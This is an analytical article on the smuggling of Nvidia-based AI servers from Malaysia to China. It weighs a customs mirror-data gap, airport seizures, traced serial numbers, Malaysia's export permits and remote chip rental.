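Nobody has counted the AI servers that reach China through Malaysia. The best clue to the total is a gap in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz at the research group Epoch AI, compares the two figures and finds a pattern consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling.

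### What else could explain the gap?

The comparison uses mirror trade statistics. The exporting and importing countries each record the same shipment, so their totals should roughly agree. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a smuggler has good reason to mislead customs officers in Malaysia but much less reason in China, where selling these chips is legal. Smuggled servers can therefore appear in China's figures but not in Malaysia's.

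Juniewicz was right to be cautious and say "consistent with," because mirror statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. Import values, for example, usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't. But even a generous 10% for shipping would raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion only to $0.66 billion. Mark-ups matter more, since smuggled hardware can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. If Chinese importers declared those prices, the missing $3.2 billion would be $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion of servers at the original price.

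Customs codes are another source of error. In Taiwanese trade data, the heading for computers (8471) covers everything from cheap laptops to AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Narrower codes separate some of these products, but two customs services can still classify the same machine differently.

A bigger problem is that China's import figures normally list goods under the country where they were made, while Malaysia's export figures go by the destination on the paperwork. China would record a server built in Johor and sold through a Hong Kong distributor as an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia would record it as an export to Hong Kong. Enough of these sales would produce the gap without any smuggling. China's convention also complicates the smuggling explanation, because a server built in California and smuggled through Malaysia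 should appear in China's figures as American unless the importer declared it as Malaysian.

Malaysia does make servers lawfully. TrendForce (2025), a market-research firm, cited a Taiwanese newspaper report that Wiwynn began mass-producing server racks in Johor in 2023 and motherboards in 2024. According to the same report, Supermicro began shipping from Johor at the end of 2024, some months before the May 2025 shipments described earlier. Even if it began then, Supermicro's plant was shipping for only about half of the period Juniewicz studied.

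Some of the servers that Malaysia sent to China could have been lawful AI servers. Until April 2025, Nvidia needed no licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with US rules. Epoch AI puts China's imports of H20s at almost $18 billion. If 18% of that had arrived in servers built in Malaysia and sold through a third country, it would account for the whole gap. There is no evidence that this happened on such a scale. Monthly figures would help test this explanation, because lawful H20 sales should have dropped sharply after April 2025, while there is no reason to expect smuggling to have dropped.

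Smuggling probably explains much of the gap, given the cases below, but the $3.2 billion is an unreliable estimate of the amount smuggled. It could be too high for any of the reasons above, or too low because it leaves out smuggled servers that China recorded as coming from somewhere else.

### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers containing advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The shipment, labelled as electric components, was travelling from one Asian country to another, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Officials would not name either country. They valued the servers at about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million).

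Customs officials suspect that one syndicate was behind this shipment and four others. One of the four was a shipment of 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit, which officers found at the airport in June, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) puts the total for all five cases at more than 100 million ringgit, so the other three were probably small. Police had arrested nobody by 28 October.

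The seizures are good evidence that smugglers use Malaysia as a stopover for AI servers. They don't establish that Supermicro made any of the servers or that the servers were going to China, though China is the obvious suspected destination. They also illustrate how a gap in the trade figures can arise. Goods that pass through a free trade zone may never enter Malaysia's export statistics, and a server labelled as a component would be recorded under the wrong code.

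### From a Malaysian customer to Shanghai

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. Bloomberg had found the chips' serial numbers in Chinese documents. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carried the report, links the site to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed.

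Three days later, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers to equipment it shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. According to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), the equipment included a system with 72 chips. Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it didn't know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. It requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers. It believed it had since sold this customer small quantities of additional equipment.

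This is stronger evidence than the trade gap, because it connects a particular machine to a buyer in Malaysia and a building in China. But it accounts for very little of the $3.2 billion. It also came to light through paperwork in China, not a check on the customer in Malaysia.

Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. The missing 50,000 would be worth about $1.7 billion, or half of the trade gap. Some of them may already be counted in that gap, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

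### The Singapore fraud case

Supermicro was also named in an earlier case. Singapore police arrested three men in February 2025 over servers containing Nvidia chips that had gone on to Malaysia, according to Pacific Forum, a policy institute in Hawaii. Prosecutors charged them with fraud, alleging that they had lied to the suppliers about who would use the servers. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers and that he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

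Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes two entries that match this case, totaling about 15,600 H100 chips worth $390 million. Prosecutors have since charged a fourth executive, according to The Straits Times, but no verdict appears to have been reported. Convictions might not establish where the servers went, because the alleged crime is lying to the suppliers.

### How many servers would $3.2 billion buy?

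The servers seized in October averaged roughly $400,000 each. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent 8,000 servers. The servers seized in June averaged only about $180,000, perhaps because they had older or fewer chips. Using that lower price would more than double the estimate.

| Price per server | Basis | Servers | GPUs, at eight per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | October 2026 seizure | 8,000 | 64,000 |
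| $300,000 | Low price for a recent server with eight GPUs | 10,700 | 85,000 |
| $180,000 | June 2026 seizure | 17,800 | 142,000 |

These numbers are based on three assumptions. The weakest is that the whole gap consists of smuggled AI servers. The others are that each server holds eight GPUs and that prices in 2024 and 2025 were similar to those officials gave in 2026.

Smuggling on this scale would not take much cargo space. A server with eight GPUs weighs about 130 kilograms, so 8,000 of them would weigh about 1,000 tonnes, which a large cargo plane could carry in roughly ten loads over two years. The two airport seizures totaled 102 servers worth about $25 million. If the trade in 2026 continued at the previous two years' average of about $1.6 billion a year, customs caught less than 2% of it.

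Malaysia would still be one of several routes. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 466,000 advanced chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. The numbers in the table would be 14% to 30% of the central estimate. Epoch AI based its estimate on alleged diversions and on the resale market in China, and says the main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. It assumes that investigators and journalists find between 10% and 80% of it.

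*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a newer, higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. Some of the difference could be chips that arrived in 2026.

### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia tightened its rules under American pressure. In March 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported. On 14 July, Malaysia began requiring permits to export high-performance AI chips of US origin. Anyone planning to ship them must notify the government at least 30 days ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). They must also report any reasonable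 suspicion that someone will misuse the chips.

The rule covers both these chips and servers containing them. It applies to goods in transit and in free trade zones, so the servers at the airport needed a permit even though they were only passing through. According to Popular AI, the shipper fills in a form giving the chip model, destination, end user and intended use, and officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. Supermicro would have to follow the same steps to export AI servers from Johor.

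The rule's main weakness is that it relies on shippers to report their own shipments. A smuggler who labels servers as components never fills in the form, so officials have to inspect the cargo to find them. The trade ministry promised "strict legal action" against offenders, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*, but the threat will do little to deter smugglers if officials catch few shipments.

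Malaysia also has limited knowledge of which AI chips are in the country. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that the country requires no licence to import AI chips and that data centres don't have to disclose who uses them. In November 2026, after the revelations about Megaspeed, the trade ministry was still checking with customs whether companies had re-exported any of the chips they had imported.

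### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

A Chinese company can also use AI chips in Malaysia without moving them, by renting servers in a Johor data centre and running its models on them over the internet. This was generally legal under the US rules in force when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, provided the customer was not under sanctions and the work was not for a prohibited purpose. Epoch AI therefore left rented chips out of its smuggling figures.

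In March 2025, engineers from Chinese companies reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models in data centres there and take the models home (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia investigated and found no evidence of illicit trade in chips, which is unsurprising because in this account the chips never left the country.

Remote use may be as large as the alleged smuggling. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If a quarter of that half powers AI chips, at 1.5 kilowatts each, Chinese customers would be using about 117,000 of them. The one-quarter share is an assumption, but the result falls within the table's range of 64,000 to 142,000 GPUs.

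On 16 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued rules requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia and four other countries, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. The rules target data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so a server can now need a licence even if it stays in Johor.

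The new rule could have mixed effects on smuggling. The US government will learn more about who uses chips in Malaysia, and companies that lose their licences will have fewer chips to divert. But Chinese companies that used to rent chips legally will have more reason to buy smuggled ones.

### Does building servers in Johor raise the risk?

Smugglers don't seem to need a factory nearby. The servers seized at the airport had arrived by air from another country, and Supermicro allegedly built many of Company-1's servers in the United States. Flying a $400,000 server across Asia adds little to its price. A local factory could still make diversion easier by putting more servers within reach of resellers, and there is some evidence that resellers look for stock in Malaysia. WireScreen found at least one Chinese company that offered restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers and said it had obtained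 them in Malaysia.

Building servers in Malaysia can also remove a customs record. When Supermicro ships a server from San Jose, it normally has to tell US customs who will receive it. A server trucked from Senai to a Malaysian buyer crosses no border, so neither country's customs service has a record of the sale. If the buyer then smuggles the server out, investigators have one fewer record to check against the buyer's account. This is an inference from how customs works and is not based on a specific case.

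As exports from Johor grow, smuggling will also become harder to spot in mirror statistics. Lawful sales of Malaysian-made servers, some of them through other countries, would create their own gaps between reported exports and imports.

Supermicro does know the serial number and buyer of every server it builds. Such records can help investigators but do little on their own. In Gigabyte's case, they led to the first buyer, and only after the serial numbers had turned up in China. Supermicro could keep the same records at a plant in California, so they are little reason to build in Malaysia.

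Direct delivery is a better reason to think a local factory could lower the risk. Supermicro could truck finished racks from Senai to a data centre in Johor, install them and return a few months later to check that they were still running. That would avoid the warehouses and freight companies where servers allegedly disappeared in the American case. Dummy servers wouldn't fool an engineer who logged in to check them. This is again inference, as there is no public evidence that Supermicro makes such visits in Johor. The 72-chip system in Shanghai also suggests that size alone doesn't keep a large system in place.

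The factory's location probably matters much less than who the buyers are and how carefully Supermicro checks them. A reseller with convincing paperwork can order from San Jose or Taiwan as easily as from Senai. Local production would noticeably increase the risk if Supermicro used it to sell to more small Malaysian buyers with no data centres of their own. It could reduce the risk if most of the racks went straight to large data centres that Supermicro's engineers could visit.
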